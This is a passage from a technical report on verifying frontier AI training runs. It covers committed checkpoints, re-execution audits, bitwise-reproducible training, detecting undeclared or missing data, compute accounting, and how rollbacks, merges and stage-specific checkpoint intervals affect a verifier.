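These results give little indication of how much noise a frontier model would produce, but the chance of a false alarm would still grow with the number of segments checked. If an audit of ten segments has a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and false alarms are independent, an audit of 100 segments has a 26 per cent chance. A 1 per cent audit under the 10,000-checkpoint schedule samples 100 segments, so a single failure there should start an investigation rather than be treated as conclusive.

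The calibration method would also have to change at frontier scale. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier performs a full training run, and the complete check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Re-running each sampled segment several times would take less computation. If the developer was honest, the committed end checkpoint should lie about as far from the re-runs as they lie from one another. If the developer used undeclared data, the committed checkpoint should lie farther from the re-runs than they lie from one another. Three re-runs of every segment in a 1 per cent audit of the illustrative run would take 72 hours on a cluster as fast as the original.

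This comparison works only if the re-runs vary as much as the developer's own run might have. Re-runs on identical machines with the same layout could match one another exactly and still differ from an honest run that used a different layout.

### Removing the noise

A developer can also make training bitwise reproducible by arranging its calculations so that an honest re-run gives exactly the same bits. The verifier then needs no tolerance and can compare hashes instead of weights. Even one undeclared document would almost certainly change at least one bit of the result. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks can miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because a few documents are enough to plant one.

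Srivastava and colleagues removed the noise by controlling the rounding. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which erases most differences between chips. Occasionally a result lies almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers, so one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding directions, and the verifier copies them in the close cases. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the verifier's re-run took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

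The size of the log is a serious obstacle for larger runs. Training the language model produced about 20 megabytes of compressed log for a step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a step of 50 million tokens would produce nearly 2 terabytes, even for such a small model. Srivastava and colleagues also left multi-machine training for future work.

Most recent systems fix the order of addition instead. The slowdown is small if the verifier will use the same hardware and layout. Rhyner and colleagues list 2 per cent for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. The slowdown is larger if the layout may change. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order the same however many GPUs share a layer, and Rhyner and colleagues put its slowdown at 22 to 63 per cent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with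 Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20 per cent of matrix-multiplication speed for kernels rewritten to give the same answer at any batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieves identical results across three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for some layers and only when running a finished model.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, applied the idea to a complete pretraining run of their 1.61-billion-parameter model, OPEN-1B. They fixed the order of every sum and the rounding method, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the data does not depend on the number of machines. Anyone can therefore replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and expect the same bits. But Rhyner and colleagues put the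 running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training. At that rate, the illustrative 100-day run would take 520 to 680 days.

CertiSum, built by Rhyner and colleagues, is much faster because it avoids rounding in the sums, so the order of addition no longer matters. Numbers in the 4-bit format are small whole numbers multiplied by a power of two. The GPU adds their products in a 32-bit format that holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴, the GPU never has to round. This was true of 99.2 per cent of the matrix-multiplication results when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on web text. CertiSum keeps the results it can quickly prove exact and recalculates the others by a slower, exact method.

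With CertiSum, the weights and optimizer state matched to the last bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps, and after four changes of layout on AMD chips. On the larger inputs tested, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, but was still about as fast as 16-bit training or faster. The experiments used at most four GPUs, and the comparison between manufacturers used 4,096 tokens per step, whereas the illustrative run uses 50 million.

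*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so much less state changed than in full training.

| Work | Training tested | Exact match across | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million and 117 million parameters | three NVIDIA GPU types | 1.2–1.4 times |
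| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, full pretraining | GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA chips, several layouts | 1.12–1.61 times (4-bit training) |

### Has anyone done this at frontier scale?

The Chinese company DeepSeek has come closest to showing that frontier training can be re-run bit for bit. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes end-to-end deterministic kernels with minimal loss of speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* calls this a frontier training system. But the evidence is DeepSeek's own account, and no outside party is known to have replayed part of the run. Deterministic kernels also guarantee the same result only on the same kind of machine, and a verifier may have different chips. Bitwise reproducible training at frontier scale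 is therefore credible but still needs independent demonstration.

Training that is deterministic only on the developer's own hardware would still help a verifier who can use that hardware. A checkpoint rule could require developers to train in a deterministic mode where one exists and to record the kernels and layout. The verifier could then re-run the training on the same setup and require an exact match.

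An exact comparison also makes it easier to investigate a failure. In Srivastava and colleagues' procedure, both sides hash the weights at regular points and use a binary search to find where their results first diverge. If they hash every step, the search takes about nine comparisons in a 400-step segment, and a third party then needs to re-run only one step. The cause might be undeclared data or a faulty chip. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends deterministic training for tracking down hardware problems.

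### Verifying without the developer's hardware

A verifier with a smaller cluster waits longer and probably sees more noise, because fewer GPUs mean a different layout. At one hundredth of the original speed, re-running a 400-step segment of the illustrative run would take ten days. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to retrain the drawn segment on the developer's own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then draws one of the shorter segments, and repeats the request if that is still too long to re-run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the slow cluster could re-run one of the new segments in six hours. This would directly check only a fortieth of the original segment, but rounding differences would have less time to grow.

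The verifier can re-run part of the model instead of all of it. The AFTUNE system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* re-runs a few layers over a few steps in a protected area of an ordinary processor, and accepts small differences from the GPU's results. It checked four layers of a 14-billion-parameter model over 16 steps in about two minutes. For this, the developer must store the values passed between groups of layers as well as the weights. With those settings, the stored data came to 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples.

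Choi and colleagues tested how well each Pythia checkpoint fits the text declared for the segment before it, which requires no retraining. Together with checking the seed, this test takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. It can expose a false account of the declared data, but it cannot find undeclared documents that the verifier does not have. To find those, the verifier still has to re-run the training on its own machines, on the developer's under supervision, or on a neutral cluster with suitable chips.

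## How the interval between checkpoints affects the detection of undeclared data

A verifier who re-runs a sample of segments catches undeclared data only if the sample includes a segment in which the developer used such data and the re-run produces a checkpoint noticeably different from the committed one. A shorter interval affects both conditions because it gives the verifier more segments to draw from and makes each one smaller.

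### Drawing an altered segment

Call a segment altered if the developer trained on undeclared data in it. Suppose that a fraction f of the segments are altered and that the verifier draws q segments at random. One draw misses the altered segments with probability 1 − f, and all q draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^q. Therefore

chance of drawing at least one altered segment = 1 − (1 − f)^q

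If 1 per cent of the segments are altered and the verifier draws ten, the chance of drawing at least one altered segment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the verifier will draw, so the developer must make its commitments before the draw. It also treats the draws as independent. A real verifier would not draw the same segment twice, which makes the true chance of drawing at least one altered segment very slightly higher. The formula gives the chance of catching the developer only if re-running an altered segment always reveals the alteration.

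The table applies the formula to the illustrative run, with a 1 per cent audit in every case. The run is invented, so the percentages are calculations rather than measurements.

| Extent of the undeclared data | 100 segments, 1 drawn | 1,000 segments, 10 drawn | 10,000 segments, 100 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One continuous day (1% of the run) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Ten continuous days (10% of the run) | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

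A verifier that draws a fixed fraction of segments is equally likely to draw a single altered one whether the training run is divided into 100 segments or 10,000. But using 10,000 segments limits how much the developer could have done in the altered one, because each segment holds 2 billion declared tokens instead of 200 billion.

The chance of detection rises sharply in the second row because one day of training is one segment under the first schedule and 100 segments under the last. In a 1 per cent audit, each altered segment has a 1 per cent chance of being sampled, so the chance of sampling at least one is roughly 1 − 0.99^K, where K is the number of altered segments. One hundred short segments cover the same amount of training as one day-long segment, but they are spread across the run, so they are much more likely to include altered training.

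By the same calculation, a verifier who wants a 95 per cent chance of sampling part of a one-day alteration must re-run 95 of 100 segments, 258 of 1,000 or 294 of 10,000. On a cluster as fast as the original, that takes about 95, 26 or 3 days. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent of training compute much more readily than one of 20 per cent. By that standard, 95 per cent assurance looks acceptable only with the densest schedule, where the overhead is about 3 per cent.

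However, a shorter interval improves the odds of detection only when the altered training is concentrated in part of the run. If undeclared documents are scattered at random, the odds depend on the fraction of the run that is audited. Suppose the run contains 100 such documents, and that training is bitwise reproducible, so a single extra document is enough to make a re-run fail. Each document has a 1 per cent chance of being in the audited part of the run. The chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, under all three schedules. With 300 documents it is 95 per cent, and with ten it is 10 per cent.

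### How the formula compares with tests

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with the ten-segment audits of small networks described earlier, using runs in which the last 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the training never took place. The measured ranges cover three types of network, with 45 runs of each type at each percentage.

| Share of training fabricated | Runs that should pass, by the formula | Runs that passed |
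|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent figure comes from the convolutional network, for which 22 of 45 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 21 of these passes, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, whereas about 14 such misses would be expected by chance. The remaining pass involved the partly computed segment described earlier, which fell within a loose tolerance. The excess passes therefore came mainly from unlucky draws, and the verifier almost always detected a fabricated segment when it drew one.

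The formula also lets a verifier choose the number of draws in advance. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 29 draws give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them, however many segments the run has. A single altered segment is much harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of finding it with ten draws at between 1.5 and 12 per cent for their runs, depending on the number of segments.

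These tests are more informative about whether the verifier selects an altered segment than about whether it would recognise one. A segment that nobody computed is easy to recognise, because its committed end is wrong by the full distance the weights should have moved. Undeclared data would usually cause a smaller error. In the closest experiment, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the training examples had wrong labels or inverted images. The verifier rejected all 405 of these runs, but the corrupted examples affected every segment, so any draw would hit an altered one. Nguyen and colleagues expect that data from outside the declared set would also fail re-execution, but they did not test this directly. Researchers have defeated earlier published schemes based on re-execution, so catch rates measured against fixed, known alterations are not guarantees.

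### Recognising a small addition

Suppose the developer of the illustrative run adds 1 billion undeclared tokens at one point, equivalent to 20 extra optimizer steps. The longer the segment, the more declared data surrounds the addition.

| Checkpoints | Declared tokens per segment | 1 billion extra tokens, as a share of the segment | Extra tokens equal to 1% of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 billion | 0.5% | 2 billion |
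| 1,000 | 20 billion | 5% | 200 million |
| 10,000 | 2 billion | 50% | 20 million |

Measurement is needed to establish how far such an addition would move the final weights, but a rough estimate can assume that the weights move in a straight line and that each undeclared token moves them as far as a declared one. The reproduction error is then close to the share in the third column, or a little below it for large additions. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the verifier would miss the billion tokens in a daily segment but notice them in either of the shorter segments.

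On the same assumption, the last column gives the smallest addition the verifier could expect to notice. Under the densest schedule, this is 20 million tokens, or about 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a developer claimed to have removed a few hundred papers on dangerous pathogens, no schedule in the table would let a verifier confirm that claim with a 1 per cent tolerance. The verifier could confirm it only if training were bitwise reproducible, or close to it.

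Shorter intervals make a concentrated addition easier to recognise whether rounding noise compounds or partly cancels over a segment. If it compounds, the benefit of shorter segments is greater than the table shows. If it partly cancels, a segment 100 times shorter has about ten times as much noise relative to its movement, but the billion tokens make up a 100 times larger share of its data, so they still stand out ten times more clearly.

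Shorter intervals between checkpoints do not help the verifier detect undeclared data spread evenly over the whole run. A billion tokens spread this way would make up 0.005 per cent of the illustrative run's data and the same share of every segment, whatever its length. Any segment the verifier drew would therefore be altered, but the verifier would need a nearly exact re-run to notice.

To detect undeclared data, an audit must both select the segment that contains it and recognise the discrepancy. If a billion undeclared tokens are added in one place, an audit that re-runs 1 per cent of the segments has a 1 per cent chance of selecting the right one, however many checkpoints there are. Moving from 100 checkpoints to 1,000 raises the overall chance of detection from almost nothing to 1 per cent, and moving to 10,000 raises it no further. To improve on that, the verifier needs to re-run more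 of the training or find out which segments are most worth checking.

### Experiments with added data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues tested recognition directly on the GPT-2 run described earlier, whose 18 segments each held about 490 million tokens. They altered the first, tenth or last segment by adding either 50 per cent more web text from the same collection as the declared data (about 245 million tokens) or 5 per cent more text from a different source, GitHub (about 25 million tokens). They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and compared the results with truthfully reported runs.

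Re-running the altered segments on only the declared data revealed both kinds of added data through the distance between the re-run and the committed checkpoint. The altered segments stood out even before the re-run, because the weights had moved unusually far between the checkpoints at the start and end of each segment.

In the preprint, Choi and colleagues also tested a smaller addition, putting one thirty-second (about 3 per cent) more data from the same source into the first, 72nd or last of 143 training segments of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with five random seeds. Re-execution again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. The unusual movement of the weights was visible when the data was added in the middle of training.

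Choi and colleagues left this experiment out of the later conference version and worded their conclusion more cautiously. The preprint described even small additions as detectable by re-execution. The conference version instead attributes a larger movement of the weights to a significant amount of added data or data from a different source.

In the illustrative run, one thirty-second of a segment is 6.25 billion tokens with 100 checkpoints, 625 million with 1,000 and 62.5 million with 10,000. These experiments do not show that the same share would be detectable in a model with 1 trillion parameters, where the noise and the effect of each document may differ. Detection also depends on the type of data. Papers on pathogens may resemble the declared biology papers more closely than GitHub files resemble web text, so a 5 per cent addition of dangerous material may be harder to detect than a 5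 per cent addition of code.

A more recent experiment suggests that adding documents to a training run also affects the model's results on other documents, though it did not test an audit. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with 12,414 document copies inserted at planned positions. It compares the resulting model with one from the original developer's run. The two models also differed on documents that nobody had inserted, and the difference was largest in the subject area that had received most of the inserted tokens, which suggests that the data caused it. But the new run had to resume from checkpoints four times, and the paper acknowledges that differences in how the two runs were executed could explain part of the gap. A verifier whose re-runs are inexact has the same difficulty separating the effect of data from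 the effect of hardware and software.

Choi and colleagues state that their tests would miss a modest amount of added data in a small number of segments. They conclude that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. They define the verifier's aim as ruling out additional data from a disallowed source above some fraction of the declared amount. A regulation that relied on re-execution within a tolerance would be better if it also specified this fraction, because the check cannot confirm a promise of "no undeclared data".

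### Why missing documents are easier to find

The Pythia test described earlier checks the declared documents without any retraining. It works because a language model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage for a document by comparing the model's prediction error on that document with its average error on documents held out of training:

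memorization = average error on held-out documents − error on this document

Memorization is calculated at the checkpoints before and after a segment. It should jump between the two for documents that the developer used in the segment.

To estimate how many declared documents the developer skipped, the verifier first finds the range that contains the lowest 10 per cent of jumps among held-out documents, then measures the share of declared documents that fall in that range. Skipped documents should behave like held-out documents, so a tenth of them should fall in the range. If 0.5 per cent of declared documents do, the developer can have skipped at most 5 per cent of the declared documents (0.5% ÷ 10%). If 5.5 per cent do, the limit is 55 per cent. Because the result is an upper limit, a high figure is a reason to re-run the segment but does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

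Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 segments from which they had left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data. Using a 1 per cent sample of the documents and 20 random seeds, they consistently told complete segments from incomplete ones. The method also gave a tight limit for the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, but not for the 70-million-parameter model. Memorization was generally clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for frontier use. It was weaker near the end of training, which is one argument for more frequent checkpoints in that period.

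This method cannot detect undeclared documents because the verifier cannot measure the model's error on text it does not have. In the GPT-2 experiments, the memorization results for the declared data looked the same even when the segment contained 50 per cent more data than declared. A verifier with its own copies of particular dangerous papers could in principle test for those, but a negative result would apply only to the papers tested.

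Longer intervals weaken the missing-data test only a little. When Choi and colleagues increased the interval to 5,000 steps on the billion-parameter Pythia model, the estimated upper limit on missing data rose but was still only about 5 per cent. Checkpoints 5,000 steps apart may still be too far apart for detecting undeclared data, because a longer segment dilutes any added data, and this dilution does not affect the missing-data test.

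A shorter interval shows the order of the data more precisely. The test can show which segment a document belonged to but not where in the segment the developer used it. In the illustrative run, the test can therefore locate a document to within 200 billion tokens under the sparsest schedule and 2 billion under the densest.

The computation needed to check for undeclared data hardly depends on the interval between checkpoints. For each segment, the verifier measures errors on a 1 per cent sample of the declared documents at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples of the same size, making four measurements in all. Choi and colleagues assume that measuring an error takes a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the four measurements take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, the 1.3 per cent of training compute mentioned earlier. For the illustrative run, this is about 32 hours on the original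 cluster. A 1 per cent re-execution audit brings the total to about 2.3 per cent.

### Choosing which segments to re-run

A random audit of 1 per cent of segments will usually miss a single altered segment, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. The simplest is to measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, which requires no training, only a subtraction for each weight. The verifier can then compare each segment with its neighbours.

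With this test, a shorter interval makes a single altered segment much easier to detect, because the verifier examines every segment and no longer has to happen to select the altered one. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, a billion extra tokens lengthen the movement by 0.5 per cent in a daily segment and by 50 per cent in a 14.4-minute one. The first increase would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, while the second should be obvious. How much neighbouring segments vary in an honest frontier run is an open question, and Choi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to later work.

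Comparing neighbouring segments does not reveal undeclared data if all of them contain it, because none stands out. Choi and colleagues therefore re-run some randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones. Random selection is most effective when alterations are widespread, and the distance test when they are concentrated.

The verifier has to divide its budget between random draws and segments that the distance test marks as suspicious. Under the 10,000-checkpoint schedule, a 1 per cent audit covers 100 re-runs. If the verifier spends half of them on suspicious segments, the remaining 50 random draws have a 39 per cent chance of hitting a one-day alteration, compared with 63 per cent if all 100 were random. This split is reasonable if the distance test works, because a one-day alteration would have to escape both the test and the random draws.

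Statistics reported by the developer are weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues built an automated screen for anomalies in statistics such as the size and direction of the gradients at each step. After calibration, the screen's F1 score was between 0.43 and 0.61, where 1 means catching every bad run with no false alarms. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. The screen also relies on the developer to report true statistics. A verifier that already holds committed checkpoints would do better to calculate its own statistics from them.

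Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage in all such screening, because the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, which Shavit compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The verifier could also apply tests devised years later to an old record, if someone still has the checkpoints.

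### Accounting for time and computing power

Training on undeclared data lengthens the run unless it replaces some of the declared training. In the illustrative run, a billion extra tokens take 20 steps, or about 7 minutes. This would delay the arrival of the hashes by 0.5 per cent of a daily segment, 5 per cent of a 2.4-hour segment or 50 per cent of a 14.4-minute segment.

Hardware failures would obscure many such delays. At the Llama 3 rate of about one every three hours, the illustrative run would have about 800 interruptions in 100 days. Under the densest schedule, nearly 8 per cent of segments would contain one, and a restart can easily take several minutes. Timing becomes more useful if the developer commits to its failure logs along with its checkpoints. The verifier can then set aside the delays that logged failures explain and add the segments with unexplained delays to its list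 for re-running.

The verifier can also account for the compute used over the whole run. Shavit puts total training compute first among the properties that monitoring could establish. The verifier calculates the total from the number of chips, their measured speed and the hours they were in use, then subtracts the compute needed for the declared training, repeated work after failures, and testing. The remainder is the most compute the developer could have used for undeclared training on those chips.

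The missing-data test makes this account more reliable. By itself, the account shows only that the cluster did the right amount of work, some of which could have been training on other data. If the verifier has also confirmed that the developer trained on nearly all the declared documents, any undeclared training is limited to the unexplained remainder plus the work that would have gone into the small share of declared documents that might be missing.

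Compute accounting that is accurate to 1 per cent still leaves room for 200 billion undeclared tokens in the illustrative run, as much as a whole day's training. Ruling out 1 billion undeclared tokens would require accuracy to 0.005 per cent, or about 7 minutes in a 100-day run. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large amount of undeclared data but not a small collection of dangerous documents.

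It also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. To account for the others, Shavit proposes an international directory of who owns each AI chip. Governments would start the directory at the factories that can make sufficiently advanced chips (he counted fewer than two dozen in 2023) and update it whenever a chip changed hands. Inspectors would check a random sample of entries against the actual machines.

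## Restarts, branches, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The illustrative run is simpler than real training because it uses one data mixture throughout and never returns to an earlier checkpoint. Frontier developers train a model in stages with different data, go back to earlier checkpoints when something goes wrong, and sometimes combine separately trained versions into one. The verifier therefore has to know that a re-run segment belongs to a deployed model's history before counting it as evidence about that model.

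*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents one such history in unusual detail. The K2 team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six open models with their training logs, data, code and 380 checkpoints. The largest has 375 billion parameters. Its stages, in order, were:

| Stage | Tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, phase 1 | 7.05 trillion | started from random weights |
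| Pretraining, phase 2 | 8.05 trillion | new data mixture, optimizer state discarded |
| Mid-training 1 | 1.09 trillion | started from an average of four checkpoints, 32,000-token texts |
| Mid-training 2 | 503 billion | 128,000-token texts |
| Mid-training 3 | 117 billion | 512,000-token texts |
| Mid-training 4 | 201 billion | same text length |
| Reinforcement learning | depends on the length of the model's answers | five separate specialists, merged into one model |
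| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion | example answers aimed at remaining weaknesses |

Mid-training continues ordinary next-token prediction on more carefully chosen data, including long documents.

### Rollbacks and abandoned branches

Prediction error sometimes jumps suddenly during training, which developers call a loss spike. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a complete pretraining run without one, but the K2 team had many. While pretraining its largest model, the team restarted from a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

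One spike took the error from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the spike returned in five of the six attempts that got far enough. It disappeared only after the team went back to step 196,000. If nobody changed the settings between those six attempts, small rounding differences must have determined which of them failed. A verifier who re-runs a segment close to a spike could have the same problem, and should repeat the re-run before treating a mismatch as evidence.

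Some developers also change what the model trains on. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, had roughly 20 spikes, and that its developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a 300-billion-parameter model whose training software skipped the affected update and put its data back at random into later batches. In both cases the data order departs from any order the developer committed to before training. The developer would have to log each departure when it happens, so that the verifier can re-run training with the data in the order actually used.

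Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may not be enough to stop spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that they returned after simple rollbacks. It describes a change to the training procedure, after which the network that routes each token to a part of the model no longer updated in step with the rest. A verifier would have to reproduce that change as well as the rollback.

A rollback leaves two histories, the path that led to the final model and the branch that the developer abandoned. Data used only on the abandoned branch cannot have trained the final model, because none of that branch's weights carried over into it. The developer should still commit to checkpoints on the abandoned branch. Otherwise it could choose after training which branch to present as the real one.

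Abandoned branches also complicate the compute accounting described in the previous section. If every K2 rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the repeated work would have equalled 36 per cent of the 450,000 steps that were kept. The true share must be well below that, but even a few per cent would exceed the accounting's intended 1 per cent margin of error.

Step numbers are a poor way to identify checkpoints in such a record. The K2 team restarted its counter at the second phase, so two different checkpoints carry the number 200,000. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was corrupted. Its developers continued from step 2,909, so the logs of the two stages overlap by 100 steps. A rule that treated every overlap as a violation would penalise an honest repair. It would be better for each checkpoint's entry to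 give the hash of the checkpoint it came from and the reason for any jump in step number. The ledger proposed by Nguyen and colleagues similarly keeps every attempt a scientist submits, including the rejected ones.

### Continuity

A training record is continuous if each segment starts where the previous one ended and the last segment ends at the deployed model. For a run with *n* segments:

hash(end of segment *i*) = hash(start of segment *i* + 1), for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1

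hash(end of segment *n*) = hash(deployed model)

The first segment must also start from weights that the verifier can reproduce from the committed seed. These comparisons need no tolerance for hardware noise, because the end of one segment and the start of the next are the same file, so their hashes match exactly.

Without continuity, every segment that the verifier re-runs could pass and still belong to a model other than the deployed one (see the first section). SciCheck (Nguyen et al.) proposes to close this gap by matching the committed hashes.

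Their proposal also needs to link the optimizer state between segments, because it affects later training steps. SciCheck commits to the weights and the optimizer state at the start of each segment, but only to the weights at its end, so matching the weights would not show that the optimizer state carried over. A developer could commit to both at every boundary, with a separate hash for each. Separate hashes would also work for K2's phase change, where the weights carried over exactly but the optimizer state was reset.

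The last link also needs care, because developers rarely deploy the file that training produced. The K2 team kept 32-bit weights during training, but the published file for its largest model stores 379 billion parameters in 758 gigabytes, or two bytes (16 bits) each. Rounding to 16 bits changes the hash, so the developer has to declare the conversion, and the verifier has to repeat it and hash the result. The same applies to the 8-bit and 4-bit versions the team released.

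A verifier can check every link in the chain, even if it re-runs only 1 per cent of the segments, because comparing hashes takes little computation. But if a record joins two unrelated runs and all its hashes match, the false join is inside a segment, where training on the declared data could not have produced the ending checkpoint from the starting one. Re-running that segment would expose the false join, but a random 1 per cent audit would probably miss it.

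In 2023, Choi and colleagues looked for signs of a join that a verifier can check across the whole record. They built a record that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. At the switch, the distance between consecutive checkpoints jumped far above its usual level. The memorization described in the previous section normally reaches back over several segments, but here it ended abruptly at the switch, because the second model had never trained on the first model's data in that order. A verifier can then re-run the suspicious segment to determine whether the record was joined there.

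These results come from a small model, and some legitimate changes during training could look similar. A new data mixture or a reset optimizer, for example, may well change how far the weights move. Memory of the earlier data should survive such a change because the weights carry over, so it is a more useful sign than weight movement when a developer says that a jump was only a change of training phase.

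### Averaged and merged checkpoints

An honest developer may produce a checkpoint by averaging earlier ones instead of by training. The K2 team started mid-training from the average of four checkpoints, saved at steps 235,500, 237,000, 238,500 and 240,000 of the second phase. Averaging smooths out the last stretch of training and partly replaces the usual reduction of the learning rate. Re-running training from the last of the four would not reproduce the average, so a strict continuity check would fail here.

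The verifier can instead repeat the calculation, which takes almost no computing power but needs all four files. The team usually kept a long-term checkpoint every 5,000 steps and deleted older ones in between. On that schedule alone, only the checkpoint at step 240,000 would have survived. A verification rule should therefore require developers to keep every checkpoint that goes into an average.

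When a developer merges several models, each needs its own continuous record back to the shared starting checkpoint, because undeclared data used to train any of them could affect the merged model. The K2 team, for example, trained five specialists from the final mid-training checkpoint, in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then combined their weights in a few minutes. *ISO* (2026) describes a merging method that uses only the checkpoints, with no further data or training. A verifier can easily check such a merge but cannot tell from it what the specialists learned.

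The continuity requirement has to allow checkpoints to be linked by training, averaging, merging or conversion. For each checkpoint, the developer declares which of these operations produced it and which earlier files were used. The verifier starts at the deployed model and works backwards until every path reaches the initial weights.

### An interval for each stage

An interval that works for pretraining can miss a late stage. With a checkpoint every 200 billion tokens, as in the sparsest schedule for the illustrative run, a stage of 117 billion tokens like K2's third mid-training stage has about a two in five chance of falling entirely between two checkpoints. Setting the interval in steps does not solve the problem, because that stage lasted 3,500 steps and K2's long-term checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. The K2 team did, however, release some checkpoints from every stage. *DeepSeek-V4*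 reports that the batch size increased during training, up to 94.4 million tokens a step for the larger model, so a fixed number of steps covered far more data late in the run than at the start.

Late training stages matter more than their share of tokens suggests. K2's third mid-training stage used 0.7 per cent of the tokens in pretraining and mid-training combined, but it was the first to train the model on texts of 512,000 tokens. Prediction error also fell faster in mid-training. It fell from 1.01 to 0.98 over the last 190,000 steps of pretraining, which used 6.4 trillion tokens, and from 0.81 to 0.65 during the first mid-training stage, which used 1.09 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the data differed and lowering the learning rate reduces the error by itself.

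A rule could handle this by setting the interval separately for each stage:

interval = the smaller of the pretraining interval and one twentieth of the stage

A new stage would begin whenever the developer changes the data mixture, the training objective or the text length, or discards the optimizer state. The developer would commit to a checkpoint at the start and end of every stage, however short. The one-twentieth figure is a judgement, meant to give even a short stage enough segments to locate a discrepancy.

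The rule would add few checkpoints to a large run. For K2's pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, with a pretraining interval of 20 billion tokens, it would add about 28 checkpoints to the 867 that a uniform interval gives, an increase of 3 per cent.

### Testing the rule on a small fine-tune

Fine-tuning can be far smaller than any stage in K2's history. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning one of the DeepSeek-V4 models for 800 steps on batches of 128 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens long, for a total of at most 0.84 billion tokens. The developers saved four checkpoints, one every 200 steps.

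Suppose the developer of the illustrative run adds a fine-tune of 1 billion tokens after pretraining. The table shows the smallest undeclared addition a verifier could expect to notice at each checkpoint interval, assuming a tolerance of 1 per cent and, as before, that every token moves the weights equally far in the same direction.

| Interval | Tokens per segment | Smallest noticeable addition | In 1,000-token documents |
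|---|---|---|---|
| Densest pretraining schedule | 2 billion | 20 million tokens | 20,000 |
| Whole fine-tune as one segment | 1 billion | 10 million tokens | 10,000 |
| One twentieth of the fine-tune | 50 million | 500,000 tokens | 500 |

The last row may be too optimistic. If rounding errors partly cancel over a segment, a segment one twentieth as long has about 4.5 times as much noise relative to its movement. The smallest noticeable addition would then be about 2.2 million tokens, which is still less than a quarter of the figure for a single segment.

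The larger gain is that the verifier no longer has to sample. At the speed of the original cluster, 1 billion tokens take about seven minutes. Even if smaller batches made the work ten times slower, the verifier could re-run the whole fine-tune in 72 minutes and would therefore check every altered segment. A rule for short stages could require a complete re-run.

Commitments at the end of each stage also help detect an undeclared fine-tune. Any training after the last declared checkpoint changes the weights, so the deployed model no longer matches the record. If the last segment instead covered 200 billion tokens, including the end of pretraining, training on an extra billion tokens could fall within the tolerance, as in the earlier example.

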